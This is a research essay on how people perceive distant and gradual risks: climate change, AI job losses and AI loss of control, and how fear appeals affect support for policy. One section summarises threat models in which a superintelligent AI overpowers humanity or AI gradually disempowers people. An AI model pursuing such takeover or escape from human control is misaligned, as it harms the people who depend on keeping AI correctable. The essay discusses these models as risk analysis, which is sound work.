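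*Psychological responses to the proximity of climate change*, a 2015 paper by Adrian Brügger and colleagues, reviewed the evidence on emphasising climate change's nearby effects. They found that earlier studies had not shown the expected gains in personal action or support for policy. They argued that such messages might work as intended, have no visible effect or backfire, depending on the audience.

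Local messages are also hard to test fairly. An article about flooding in Ohio differs from one about flooding in the Maldives in more than distance, because the floods, victims and damage differ too. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change* describes two experiments in which Schuldt and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the place the same. Participants did a visual task that portrayed the Maldives as relatively close or far away. The researchers hoped that a smaller distance would raise support for climate measures, but presented their results as evidence of the limits of localising climate change.

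Average support may also hide opposite effects on different groups. *Their Economy and Our Health* reviews experiments in which conservatives and liberals became more divided after reading about harm to distant people. In one, the gap in support for climate policy grew when the article described a health problem in a foreign country. Suppose 80% of liberals and 40% of conservatives support a law, and a message about a foreign country moves them to 84% and 36%. If the groups are equally large, overall support stays at 60%, and researchers who looked only at the average would report no effect. A local message might be worth using to avoid this division, even if it wins few new supporters.

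### How distant climate change seems

Local messages can help only if people start out seeing the danger as distant. van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023), in *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, reviewed opinion polls and found that most people think climate change is already happening and close by. They also found that people who see climate change as distant do not necessarily do less about it, and that making it feel closer does not reliably lead to more action. UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023) presents the review as a challenge to a long-standing intuition.

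*Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement* notes that people still expect climate change to harm others more than themselves, even in the United States, where communities across the country have felt its effects. According to Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, about 40% of Americans report little or no impact where they live and expect little in the next 30 years.

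These findings are compatible with the polls, because a person can believe that climate change is happening now and still expect it to harm someone else. In interviews reported in *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, 36 residents of North Frisia, on the German coast, described climate change as near in some ways and far in others, sometimes both at once. A single question about whether climate change feels "near" or "far" would not capture these mixed views.

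A campaign that tells the whole public that climate change will affect their area will therefore tell many people what they already believe. It may still influence the minority who expect no local effects, but an experiment that averages results across a general sample will understate any change in their views.

### The 63-country tournament

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 short interventions against one another and a control group. The study had 59,440 participants in 63 countries, or about 5,000 per group. According to *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, the data were collected between July 2022 and July 2023.

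Three of the interventions concerned distance or the future:

- To reduce psychological distance, participants read about recent climate-related disasters in their own country and wrote about the effects on their community.
- Another group wrote a letter to a child they were close to, who would read it as an adult, about their efforts to leave a habitable planet.
- A third group imagined their future selves writing back to them about what they should have done.

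Four others told participants that scientists agree, that more and more people are acting, that others are working together and would like them to join, or that public concern is greater than most people realise. The remaining four gave examples of successful collective action, described frightening consequences, presented climate change as a threat to the participant's way of life, or appealed to moral values such as loyalty and purity.

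The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information, and effort. To measure effort, they gave participants a tedious number-sorting task and had a real tree planted for each page completed.

In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, reducing psychological distance raised belief in climate change more than any other intervention did, but by only 2.3 percentage points. Writing a letter to a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points, so reducing distance raised it by no more than that. No intervention led people to plant more trees, and several led them to plant fewer. The effects were largely limited to people who were not sceptical about climate change.

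Belief had little room to rise, since about 85% of people worldwide already think climate change is happening, according to Sinclair and colleagues. The letter's success doesn't mean that a near date wins support, because the letter was about a time decades ahead, when the child would be an adult. It made the person affected feel close but left the harm far off. Participants were also asked to describe their own efforts, which could have changed their views by itself.

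About 24,400 of the 83,927 people who signed up are missing from the final data, which adds some uncertainty. If writing a letter drove away people with little interest in the climate, those who remained in that group would have been more supportive from the start, and the letter would look more persuasive than it was. The effects were two or three points, so even a slight imbalance could matter.

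Tree planting could have fallen for an ordinary reason, such as people being tired after a writing exercise and less willing to sort numbers. Still, the result shows that an intervention can change answers without increasing effort. Sinclair and colleagues point out that some of the interventions that most increased information sharing clearly reduced effort. But sorting numbers is not a political act, so the result is weak evidence about whether people would vote for a climate law or write to a representative.

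### Three dates for transformative AI

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran a similar test on AI with 2,440 US adults. According to *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), they randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060, while the control group read no forecast. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that the texts quoted experts who expected machines to be able to replace workers including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

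Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own and other people's jobs, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also rated several policies, including a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), money for retraining, and limits on automation.

Menon and Zhang found that, in general, the earlier dates did not make people more worried about job losses or more supportive of any of these three policies. Taken together, the three groups that read a forecast were slightly more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences were no different.

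Only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about losing a job. UC Merced's article says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but that conflicts with this result and with the published abstract, which is the more reliable source.

Only the 2060 forecast had a statistically significant effect, but this does not prove that it was more alarming than the other two. For example, if it raised worry by 0.13 standard deviations and the 2026 forecast raised it by 0.09, only the first increase would be significant in groups of this size, but the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

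The null results on policy also don't rule out small effects. With about 610 people in each group, Menon and Zhang's experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations. The letter to a future generation raised support by 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.1 standard deviations if answers had a standard deviation of 25 points. Menon and Zhang's experiment would detect an effect of that size less than half the time. Their results do make a large effect unlikely, which is evidence against campaigners' expectation that short timelines will transform public opinion.

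### When a near date is hard to believe

Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more credible. If so, an early date makes AI feel closer but also less likely, and these effects partly offset each other. Suppose someone gives the 2026 forecast a 15% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 50% chance, and discounts future harm at 3% a year. A harm of 100 would then count as about 14 under the 2026 forecast and 17 under the 2060 forecast, so the later date would concern them slightly more.

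*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) complicates this explanation. It reports a 2023 Sentience Institute survey in which the median forecast for artificial general intelligence was two years away. Anyone who shared that forecast should have found 2026 plausible, unless they doubted that such a machine would replace nurses by then. Menon and Zhang did not test how credible people found the forecasts in their own study, so the explanation remains a guess.

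Participants may also have barely changed their minds about when AI would arrive. According to UC Merced, the forecasts did not meaningfully alter people's views on when job losses would happen. In the replications of construal level theory, by contrast, changing "tomorrow" to "next year" changed how distant events felt by about a standard deviation. If the AI forecasts did not make job losses feel closer, the experiment can't show how people would respond if job losses did feel closer. It shows only that a short text with an early date did not increase support.

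Giving an earlier date did raise support in Jacobs and Matthews's pension experiment, but those participants read about a specific shortfall and a reform designed to prevent it. The AI experiment paired a more speculative danger with several policies that might not help. A worried accountant, for example, could reasonably doubt that a retraining scheme would protect her.

Other research on automation has mixed results. Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarises three earlier experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation without increasing support for policies to prepare workers. But Golin and Rauh report in *The Impact of Fear of Automation* that workers' perceived probability of losing their own jobs to automation does affect their policy preferences. Both findings can be true, because a worker may respond to learning that her own job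 is at risk but ignore a general forecast about the economy, even one that predicts change soon.

### Loss of control and opinion since 2024

Menon and Zhang asked about jobs, so their results don't show how people would respond to a prediction that humans will soon lose control of AI. The policies also differ. A basic income compensates people after machines have taken their work, while a mandatory safety test or a ban is meant to stop a dangerous system from being built or released. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans without any message about timelines. Predicting an early date might add little to support that is already broad, or it might make a vague preference more urgent.

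Warnings about loss of control also tend to feel distant in more ways than forecasts of job losses. Most workers can picture becoming unemployed, but they have never seen an AI system that people could no longer correct, so giving an earlier date would not make the event easier to imagine. Some campaigners therefore prefer to talk about harms that AI is already causing, which makes the danger feel nearer to people but also shifts their attention to a different danger.

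Menon and Zhang also questioned each participant only once, in March 2024, sixteen months after ChatGPT's release. A translator who read then that transformative AI would arrive in 2026 may have judged the forecast by a chatbot that still made obvious mistakes. If AI has since taken over half of her work, she might now find a two-year forecast much easier to believe.

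## Why gradual change goes unnoticed

Discounting and psychological distance can make people neglect a harm that has not reached them yet. People can also overlook a harm that has already arrived, because they have come to think of it as normal. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly wrote about shifting baselines, in which people's sense of what is normal drifts as conditions gradually change. For example, an angler who first fished a bay in 1990 compares today's catch with 1990's, which her grandfather might have thought poor.

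A voter whose baseline has shifted may find a summer ordinary even though it would have alarmed her twenty years ago. She needs a reminder of what summers used to be like, and persuading her to care more about the future wouldn't help much.

Writers on climate and AI often call the failure to notice gradual change the "boiling frog" effect, after an apocryphal story about a frog that stays in slowly heated water until it dies.

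### How quickly unusual weather becomes normal

*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how long people keep commenting on unusual temperatures. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts sent from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of weather words to identify those about weather. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some places and seasons had warmed much more than others since then, and some had cooled, so the researchers could check whether people commented less on temperatures they had often experienced in recent years.

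People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but the extra comment faded with repetition. In the coldest quarter of the data, temperatures 3°C below the 1981–1990 average stopped attracting extra posts once a county had experienced them for more than five years in a row. Moore and colleagues estimated that people judge the weather against what they experienced between two and eight years ago, with years two to four mattering most. In their model,

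felt anomaly = *T*(*t*) − Σ *w*(*k*) × *T*(*t* − *k*)

where *T*(*t*) is this year's temperature, *k* runs from 2 to 8 years ago, and the weights *w*(*k*) add up to 1. If the weights were equal, people would in effect be comparing this year with five years ago. Steady warming of 0.05°C a year would then always feel like 0.25°C above normal, even after 80 years, when the total had reached 4°C.

Moore and colleagues applied their estimated weights to 40 high-emissions simulations of the 21st century. The simulated United States became far hotter than it was in 1981–2010, but the typical year felt only slightly warmer than normal, and about a quarter of years felt cooler than expected.

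To test whether people stop remarking on a temperature because it no longer bothers them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention the weather. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped commenting on the temperatures. Mood captures only part of the harm, though. Someone who has bought an air conditioner may be much safer in a heatwave but feel just as irritable when walking outside.

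The results for heat are less certain than those for cold. Comments about hot, humid weeks seemed to decline even faster, but the estimates were imprecise, and the initial effect shrank when the researchers included dry heat. They looked only at average temperatures and suspect that storms, floods and wildfires are harder to get used to.

A drop in posts also doesn't prove that people have stopped noticing. People who have complained about the heat for five summers may have nothing new to say about it. And people don't have to infer from their own weather that the climate is changing. Van Valkengoed and colleagues found that most people already think it is, presumably because they have heard so from scientists and the news. Moore and colleagues did find that belief in climate change was higher in counties where recent weather was warm compared with the shifting baseline, but they call this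 an initial result and did not measure support for any policy.

A shifting baseline hides slow-building risks much better than fast exponential ones. If people compare the present with five years ago, a harm that doubles every year has grown 32-fold, and about 97% of its current level still looks abnormal. For a harm growing by 5% a year, only about 22% does. Exponential growth bias is a separate mistake because it concerns forecasts, and someone who forecasts growth badly can still be shocked by it when it comes.

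### A frozen lake and a temperature line

People may underrate a gradual trend even when they can see the whole record. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) recruited 799 Americans and kept 766 after attention checks. Each participant saw one chart about a fictional town from 1939 to 2019, showing either the average winter temperature or only whether the local lake had frozen each winter. The researchers paired each temperature chart with a lake chart that had an equally strong trend, measured by the correlation between year and outcome.

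Participants then rated how much climate change had affected the town, from 1 to 10. Those who saw the lake record gave an average of 7.5, and those who saw temperatures gave 6.6, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The lake group also perceived a larger change in the town's temperature than the temperature group did, although they hadn't seen any temperatures.

The result held up in a repeat with 440 people, and in another version with a trend line drawn through the temperatures. It also held in an experiment that used real lakes and recruited 247 people. Ratings averaged 7.8 with the freezing records and 6.7 with the temperatures, a difference of 0.49 standard deviations. But the researchers had chosen the five lakes whose freezing records showed the strongest trends, so an ordinary lake's records might make less of an impression.

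Both charts are accurate, but they show variation differently. Suppose winters warm by 6°F over 80 years, and individual winters typically fall about 3°F above or below the trend. On a temperature chart, the points scatter so widely that some early winters are as warm as some recent ones, and a viewer can attribute much of the rise to normal variation. If the lake freezes whenever the winter average is below the midpoint of that rise, the chance of a freeze falls from about 84% to 16%. The freeze chart has only two rows of points, "froze" and "did not freeze", so the viewer sees a long run of frozen winters break up and give way to a run of open water, as if something happened to the lake, perhaps in the 1980s.

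In a further experiment that recruited 398 people, 73% of those who saw a lake record said it contained a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Neither kind of chart contained one. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact of climate change higher, though this is only a correlation. A statistical model that Liu and colleagues used to look for sudden shifts made a similar mistake. With temperatures, a gradual rise could fit within the model's normal spread. When the researchers made that spread much narrower, the model became more likely to find sudden shifts in the temperatures too.

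Emotion may explain part of the difference, since people can no longer skate on a lake that doesn't freeze. The researchers tested this with 200 people by relabelling the same yes-or-no charts "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The temperature labels lowered ratings when the trend was unclear but had little effect when it was obvious.

The experiments can't show whether the temperature chart made people underestimate climate change or the lake chart made them overestimate it, because there is no right answer to how affected a town is on a scale from 1 to 10. More of the people who saw the lake chart perceived a sudden shift that wasn't there, which is why Liu and colleagues recommend showing the two charts together where possible. They did not ask participants about policy. Participants spent about two minutes on 80 years of data, which is too short for anyone's baseline to drift. The experiments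 therefore help to explain why gradual trends look unimpressive on a chart, while the Twitter data are about people getting used to a trend as they live through it.

### Accumulative risk and gradual disempowerment

Most scenarios of existential risk from AI involve a sudden catastrophe. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. In a typical example, a superintelligent system pursuing its own goal quickly overpowers humanity. The alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

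Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, hackers use household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. People usually treat such problems as matters of AI ethics rather than extinction risks. Kasirzadeh argues that they can make one another worse, and compares the process to a frog being slowly boiled. Under the accumulative hypothesis, however, the slow weakening ends in a sudden crash, which the public could hardly miss even if it might not notice the weakening beforehand.

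*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a catastrophe that may never have such a moment. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers, whose wages also make them customers worth serving. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI does this work better and more cheaply, institutions will lose much of their reason to look after people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

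The paper compares the result to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The loss also spreads between institutions. Citizens who no longer earn wages might ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people stay rich or get richer while their share of influence shrinks. Crime falls, public services improve, and elections go ahead as usual, but politicians increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean. In the absolute form, people struggle to afford land, energy and food in an economy that no longer needs them.

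The relative form seems well suited to a shifting baseline. A benefits office might let software decide 10% of claims in the first year and another 10% each year after that. An official who joins in year six would find software deciding 60% of claims, learn to work that way, and see 70% as a small change. Nobody would ever have to approve a move from 0% to 70% in one step. Unlike a hotter summer, each handover may also bring a benefit, such as faster payments, so people have less reason to complain.

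However, Moore and colleagues studied the weather, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly people come to see handing decisions to AI as normal. If the eight-year limit also applied to AI, people would stop using the world before ChatGPT as a comparison around the end of 2030.

Kulveit and colleagues think incentives, more than inattention, could keep people from coordinating to stop the process, even if the public saw it clearly. A company that keeps humans in charge may lose to a rival that doesn't, and a country may fear the same. Companies that profit from AI can also spend the money on lobbying.

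In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both papers show a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their feedback loops only make things worse. Jedlička argues that people interpret what is happening to them and organise against it, so the process could stall, reverse or turn into open conflict, perhaps before the technology is ready.

The objection works well against the boiling-frog comparison because people, unlike frogs, can talk to one another. It works less well against Kulveit and colleagues' account of the later stages, in which a state with automated police could head off protests and would no longer fear strikes. If they are right, the public's influence over governments weakens as the danger grows. That influence is the fourth premise of the argument about misperceived risk. Opposition would have to come early, which is why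 a drifting baseline would matter.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring this gradual change. Governments could track AI's share of the economy, the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and the share of popular culture that it produces. Unlike people's memories, these records would not shift over time. The lake experiments suggest that a yes-or-no measure, such as whether a human must still approve each decision to refuse a claim, would make a stronger impression on people than a slowly rising percentage, but Liu and colleagues tested only climate data.

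### What the public says about losing control

No published survey appears to have asked people to compare a gradual loss of control with a sudden takeover. Researchers separate the two. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, lists gradual loss of control as a separate category. Pollsters usually ask about control in general. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 US adults, 69% were at least somewhat concerned about "AI dominating humans". That wording could cover both scenarios, so some respondents may have pictured a robot uprising and others a benefits office gradually handing its decisions to AI.

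People often mention slow erosion when they describe AI's risks in their own words. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 US adults and included open-ended questions about these risks. According to a summary by New Space Economy (2025), 57% rated the risks to society as high. Of these, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, for instance through laziness or a loss of critical thinking, while 17% mentioned losing control of the technology.

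Some people also notice the change in themselves. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll in which 39% of chatbot users said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers instead of thinking for themselves. In the same poll, 55% of US adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically.

These answers count against the idea that gradual harm from AI goes unnoticed, at least so far. Most adults can remember working without chatbots, so they have something to compare the present with, which today's children will not. People can also observe their own laziness directly, but not how many of their government's decisions start as a machine's recommendation.

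### A test on AI's electricity use

AI's environmental harm accumulates, since every query uses a little electricity and adds to emissions. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered survey experiment on AI and the environment with 2,142 Americans. A control group read nothing. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by much more alongside other policies. Two others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity in a year as Ireland, and that AI's total demand could come to rival that of the Netherlands or Sweden. In each pair, one group's text cited a scientific study and the other's cited a news article.

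Everyone then rated several statements on scales from −100 to 100. The table shows how far each kind of message moved the average.

| Outcome | Control group's average | Effect of negative messages | Effect of positive messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | 8.5 | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | +5.4 (p = 0.027) | −4.2 (p = 0.069) |

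The negative messages raised support for regulation. According to the paper's abstract, the positive messages lowered it, but their combined effect was not statistically significant. Only the positive text that cited a news article clearly reduced support, by 6.0 points. The source made no significant difference to support for regulation, so this result doesn't show that journalists persuade people better than scientists do.

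Brodeur and colleagues also used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so gave lower p-values than conventional two-sided tests would have. This is legitimate because they registered their predictions beforehand, but a two-sided test would put the result for the negative messages at about p = 0.054, just short of significance.

Beliefs moved about five times as far as support for regulation. The negative messages raised support by the equivalent of 2.7 points on a scale from 0 to 100, almost the same as the most effective intervention in the 63-country climate tournament. Support was already fairly high, at about 71 on the same scale, which may have left less room for it to rise. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) likewise reports that most US adults consider it highly important for the government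 to minimise AI's environmental harm.

The experiment can't show whether good or bad news has more effect, because the positive texts were about buildings and the negative ones about AI in general. It also doesn't isolate the effect of gradual change, because nobody read about the same harm as a slow rise or as a sudden jump. The negative texts combined billions of small uses into one striking total, the consumption of a whole country. A message like this shows people a total they would never see by using a chatbot, much as the lake record turns 80 winters into a visible break. The experiment didn't test whether that total would move people as much as a sudden incident.

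## Fear, thoughts of death and the belief that action would work

People who notice a danger may become afraid, which could make them want protection or stop listening. Psychologists have mostly studied these reactions using fear appeals, messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation by stressing the harm they may suffer if they don't. A warning that AI could cause human extinction is a fear appeal if it comes with a recommendation, such as supporting a law.

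### The extended parallel process model

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. It relies on perceived efficacy, the belief that a proposed response would work and that people can carry it out. According to the model, someone who reads a frightening message goes through these steps:

1. She judges the threat by asking how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to her (susceptibility). If the threat seems small, she ignores the message.
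2. If the threat frightens her, she judges the proposed response by asking whether it would work (response efficacy) and whether she could do it (self-efficacy).
3. If she thinks the response would work and that she can manage it, she deals with the danger by following the advice. Witte called this danger control.
4. If she sees no good way out, she deals with her fear instead. She avoids the subject, decides that the warning exaggerates, or resents the person who gave it. This is fear control.

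The model therefore predicts that more fear helps when perceived efficacy is high and does harm when it is low. Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, found that frightening messages prompted both kinds of response, and that behaviour changed most when a strong fear appeal came with a high-efficacy message.

Fear control could also mislead pollsters. A voter who can't bear the idea of losing control of AI might call it science fiction, and a pollster would record her as seeing little risk. If the model is right, telling her more about the danger would only make her more defensive.

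Most fear appeals promote ways for people to protect themselves, such as getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. No individual can do anything similar about a loss of control over AI. For a voter, response efficacy is the belief that a law would make AI safer, which depends partly on whether she trusts the government to enforce it. Self-efficacy hardly matters when she ticks "support" in a survey, but it may matter when she wonders whether she could write a convincing letter to her representative.

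### Whether fear backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined experiments on 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The researchers also tested many of the conditions under which theorists had expected fear to backfire, and found none in which it did.

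| Comparison | Effect in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Message says the action would work or that people can do it | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Message says neither | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Message recommends a one-off action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Message recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| Very frightening message compared with a moderately frightening one | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

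These results support a weak version of Witte's model, in which efficacy statements make fear appeals more persuasive. They count against the strong version, in which fear appeals without efficacy statements backfire. They also suggest that making a moderately frightening message more frightening does not make it more persuasive, though this finding is based on only 21 samples.

However, an average can hide failures. In Wong and Cappella's 2009 experiment, one of the larger ones in the meta-analysis, a frightening message had an effect of 0.81 when efficacy was high and no effect (−0.01) when it was low. A few small experiments had negative results, such as −0.60 among 22 people who read that seeking help for bulimia would be hard. With so few people, the true effect could easily be zero. An earlier meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok reported negative effects but relied on only a handful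 of studies.

The figures for efficacy statements come from comparing different experiments, so the messages may have differed in other ways too. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined which kind of efficacy matters. Across 158 comparisons, fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they said that the recommended action works and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference. Messages that cast doubt on whether the action works still had an effect of 0.23, which fits poorly with the model's prediction that frightened people with no good remedy will turn defensive. The two meta-analyses share an author and many of the same experiments, so they don't independently confirm each other.

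AI campaigners who cite this research are relying mostly on health psychology. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed concerned health, and participants in Tannenbaum and colleagues' experiments averaged 23 years old. For environmental and social topics, the closest to AI policy, Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24, but Bigsby and Albarracín found one of only 0.06. The gap may be partly because Bigsby and Albarracín counted only intentions and behaviour, while the earlier meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues also counted attitudes, which are probably easier to change. Stated support for a law is closer to an attitude, so the larger figure may be a better guide to support and the smaller one to whether people act.

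### The argument from avoiding thoughts of death

Extinction warnings might be a special case, because they remind people that they will die. According to terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg and colleagues proposed in 1986, awareness of death causes anxiety that people work hard to control. At first they push the thought away, for example by disputing the information that prompted it. Later they protect their self-esteem and defend the values of their culture, which give them a sense of purpose beyond survival.

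Trippenbach and colleagues use this theory to explain why warnings about extinction have not mobilised the public. They argue that a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" makes readers think of their own deaths, so most dismiss it to protect themselves. They suggest that people in the AI safety community are unusual because they can hear such messages and act on them.

The argument holds only if extinction warnings trigger these defences and the defences lower support for action. The second step is doubtful even if the theory is right. Someone who holds more firmly to her existing values will resist AI regulation only if it conflicts with them, and most people already favour strong rules. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public, which they explain by viewers' ability to relate it to memories of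 the Second World War. But if reminders of death make people stop listening, a film about millions of deaths should have had the same effect.

### How well the theory has replicated

In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about dental pain. Researchers then measure an attitude such as patriotism, which should rise after thoughts of death if the theory is right. Hundreds of published experiments support the theory, but many were small, and one of the first had 32 participants.

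Larger replications have mostly failed. In *Many Labs 4* (2019), 21 laboratories tested 2,220 people and could not reproduce a classic 1994 result, whether or not the original researchers had helped design the test. Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, found no increase in patriotism among 101 Norwegians or 784 Americans. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, pooled their own failed replications and found an overall effect no different from zero.

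*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier step in the theory with 3,447 students at 22 laboratories. After writing about death or dental pain, many of the students completed word fragments such as "COFF _ _", which can become "coffee" or "coffin". Students who had written about death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six. The exercise made them think about death, but these thoughts were strongest immediately afterwards and weaker once the students had read an article about a hotel. If people at first suppressed thoughts of death, the thoughts should have been weaker at the start. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the study, explains that researchers had added the idea of suppression after the fact to explain why their effects often appeared only after a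 delay.

The theory may still be partly right. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) reviewed more than 600 experiments and concluded that some reflect real effects. It also concluded that most of the experiments had too few participants to detect those effects reliably, and that many individual findings may be spurious. It advises researchers to expect a correlation of about 0.18. An experiment would need about 240 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

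Patriotism is also an indirect measure of whether people dismiss a warning. Tannenbaum and colleagues had more direct evidence, since 89 of their 248 samples received messages that mentioned death. When researchers measured results on the same day, these messages had an effect of 0.16, compared with 0.34 for other messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues treated the two effects as equal because their confidence intervals overlapped slightly, but that test is stricter than the conventional one, which gives about p = 0.02 for the difference. When researchers waited more than two weeks to measure results, messages that mentioned death had an effect of 0.35. This fits the theory's prediction that people resist at first and respond later.

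The evidence that mentioning death makes a message less persuasive at first is weak, because the messages differed in many other ways and this was one of many comparisons. Even if the effect is real, the messages that mentioned death still persuaded people on the day they read them.

### Warnings about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence on AI does not isolate the effect of thinking about death. When they asked Americans to compare messages on six themes, messages about existential risk came last, but those about weapons of mass destruction, which also bring death to mind, did better. They report that the public took a strong interest in news stories about suicides linked to chatbots.

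*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a survey of people at a Harvard event with a talk and a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterwards. Estimates rose most among people who knew least about the subject. The respondents don't seem to have dismissed the risk, but they had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so they weren't avoiding the topic, and no comparison group heard a different talk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts became slightly more concerned after reading texts on AI safety, though the change was too small to be conclusive.

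Johanna Roniger directly tested the effects of fear and hope in a master's dissertation at Oxford, which *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* summarises. The experiment probably dates from the summer of 2023, since Roniger copied questions from polls of that year. Roniger randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which read nothing. The others read an article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

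| Outcome | How the articles compared | What went with higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived existential risk | Fearful highest, then mixed, then hopeful | Feeling afraid; finding the article credible |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three above the control group, with no significant differences between them | Feeling afraid; finding the article credible; believing that regulation would work |
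| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fearful had the strongest effect | Feeling afraid; feeling less hopeful |
| Intention to read or talk more about AI risk | Fearful and hopeful slightly above the control group | Feeling either emotion strongly |

The fearful article increased the share of people who rated existential risk from AI as "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who rated it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. If thoughts of extinction made most people defensive, the article should have lowered their risk ratings. Readers did find it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the effect of fear. But they may have doubted it simply because it was one-sided.

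Average support for a regulator was highest among people who read the hopeful article, but its lead over the other articles could be due to chance. With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller differences between the articles.

Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect" and asks readers to interpret it with caution, because Roniger tested too many things without firm hypotheses and struggled to choose the right statistical analysis. Roniger also wrote only one article for each emotional tone, so an article's effect might come from something other than its tone, such as its examples. Public opinion about AI may also have changed since people took part.

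### Turning fear into support

Roniger's results suggest that frightened people support a regulator when they believe the warning and think regulation would work. This agrees with the health research on response efficacy, and with the evidence on pensions and climate policy that people hesitate to support policies they doubt will work. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) adds that support for legal requirements depended largely on whether people thought existing policy went far enough. This differs from believing that regulation would work, because a person may think today's rules are much too weak and still doubt that stronger ones would help.

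However, Roniger did not randomly assign people's beliefs about regulation, and trust in the government may explain both those beliefs and support for regulation. Roniger notes that Republicans already saw more risk from AI but were less supportive of regulating it. They may have doubted that a regulator would work, or objected to giving the government more power even if the regulator did work.

The experiment also provides no evidence that fear without a remedy backfires. The fearful article offered no solutions, yet its readers supported a regulator more than the control group did. But the survey then suggested a remedy, a federal agency that would work like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines in the United States, so everyone who answered had a familiar solution in mind. A voter who reads a frightening article at home gets no such suggestion and might reach the point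 where Witte's model predicts she will turn away.

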